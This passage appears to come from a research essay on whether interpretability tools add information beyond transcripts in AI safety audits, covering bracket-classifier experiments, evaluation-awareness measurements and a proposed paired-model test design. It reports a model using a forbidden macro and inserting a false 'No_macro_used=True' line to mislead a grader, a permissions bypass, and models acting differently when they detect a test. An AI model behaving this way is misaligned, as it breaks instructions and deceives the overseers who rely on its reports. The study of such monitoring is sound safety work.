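- CHIVE covers only behaviour that a clean edit can explain, and the tools matter most where no such edit exists.

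These differences are real and could make the tools perform better, but nobody has yet shown that they do. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that claims about beliefs often imply a causal claim. "The model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions otherwise. They therefore recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence until an experiment confirms them. Most case studies in system cards omit what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

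### Predicting behaviour from attention patterns

Internal structure can predict behaviour on new inputs when the available outputs don't distinguish the models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. All the training strings were properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on such strings, but they disagreed on strings like ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested.

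Using only the ordinary strings, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguish positions by whether the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. However, they found no such head in 32% of the models that mostly followed the rule.

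They also compared the heads with a predictor that used only the number of layers, the number of heads, and the training weight decay. The table gives the AUROC for predicting which held-out models follow the nesting rule.

| Information used | Settings seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
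| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The attention patterns were worth examining only for models trained in a new way. New frontier models are usually trained in a new way, but the method also needs many comparable models whose behaviour on the new inputs is known.

Heads that predicted whether a model would follow the nesting rule did not always cause it to do so. Some heads always attended more to the positions that break the rule, and replacing attention with a uniform average made models with these heads follow the rule less. Another type, which switched its attention depending on the last bracket, predicted the rule about as well, but the same replacement made models with these heads follow the rule more. A tool can therefore pass a prediction test and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention. Tests on familiar inputs would not have revealed this, because the replacement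 reduced accuracy there by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

### Current use in safety assessments

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Measured evaluation awareness was 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use of Claude. In another case, Mythos Preview used a macro despite being told not to, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The autoencoder descriptions referred to misleading a grader. A reader of the transcript might well have suspected this from the false line alone, so the case shows the descriptions agreeing with the transcript more than revealing something new.

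More recent assessments score such readings on a large scale. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached this score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The 43% figure is therefore a count of causal claims, of the kind that the tools failed to support in CHIVE. The post criticises the card for offering little or no estimate of how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Such an estimate would require an experiment, such as making the same scenarios more realistic and counting how often the model acts differently.

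Demand for the tools is growing because transcripts are becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey writes that concern about this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that reads activations directly. In May 2026, Anthropic considered natural language autoencoders impractical for large-scale monitoring during training because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation. Its researchers also tried to confirm the autoencoders' findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

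### Designing a test that the transcript cannot answer

To find out what a tool adds, researchers need cases that the transcript alone doesn't settle. They can start with many claims and keep those that a transcript-only predictor rates near 50% likely. Keeping the claims it got wrong would be a mistake, because the predictor would then score 0% by construction and a coin toss would appear to beat it by 50 points. The final comparison should also use a fresh run of the predictor, so that luck in the selection doesn't lower its score.

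A stricter design uses two versions of a model that respond differently to the same edit. The bracket classifiers have this property, since they agree on ordinary strings and differ on new ones. For a language model, the steps could be:

1. Give both versions the same conversation and stop just before the behaviour would occur.
2. Sample 30 continuations from each version, with and without the edit. Keep the conversation if the edit changes the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points in one version and at most 15 in the other.
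3. Show a predictor the conversation, the edit and the tool's readings from both versions in random order.
4. Ask which version the edit affects.

Without the readings, the predictor cannot tell the versions apart and will be right half the time on average. If the readings did not help, the predictor would get 60 or more answers out of 100 right only about 3% of the time.

The company could use two releases of its model. Suppose labelling a password "confidential" stops the older release from repeating it, but the newer release repeats it anyway. The text up to that point is the same for both, so a tool that identifies the older release must be relying on information in the activations.

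The tool might still have learned only to recognise the releases. If edits affect the older release in 80 of the 100 cases, a predictor that always chooses the older release will score 80%. Edits should affect each release in half of the cases, and the final test should include pairs of models that nobody used to develop the tool. As a null comparison, the predictor should also receive readings from an unrelated conversation. If it scores equally well with those, its score does not depend on information about the conversation being tested.

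The same design works for evaluation awareness. The edit would make a test scenario more realistic, and the predictor would have to identify which version acts differently after the edit. A tool that only detects test-like wording would give similar readings for both versions and score about 50%.
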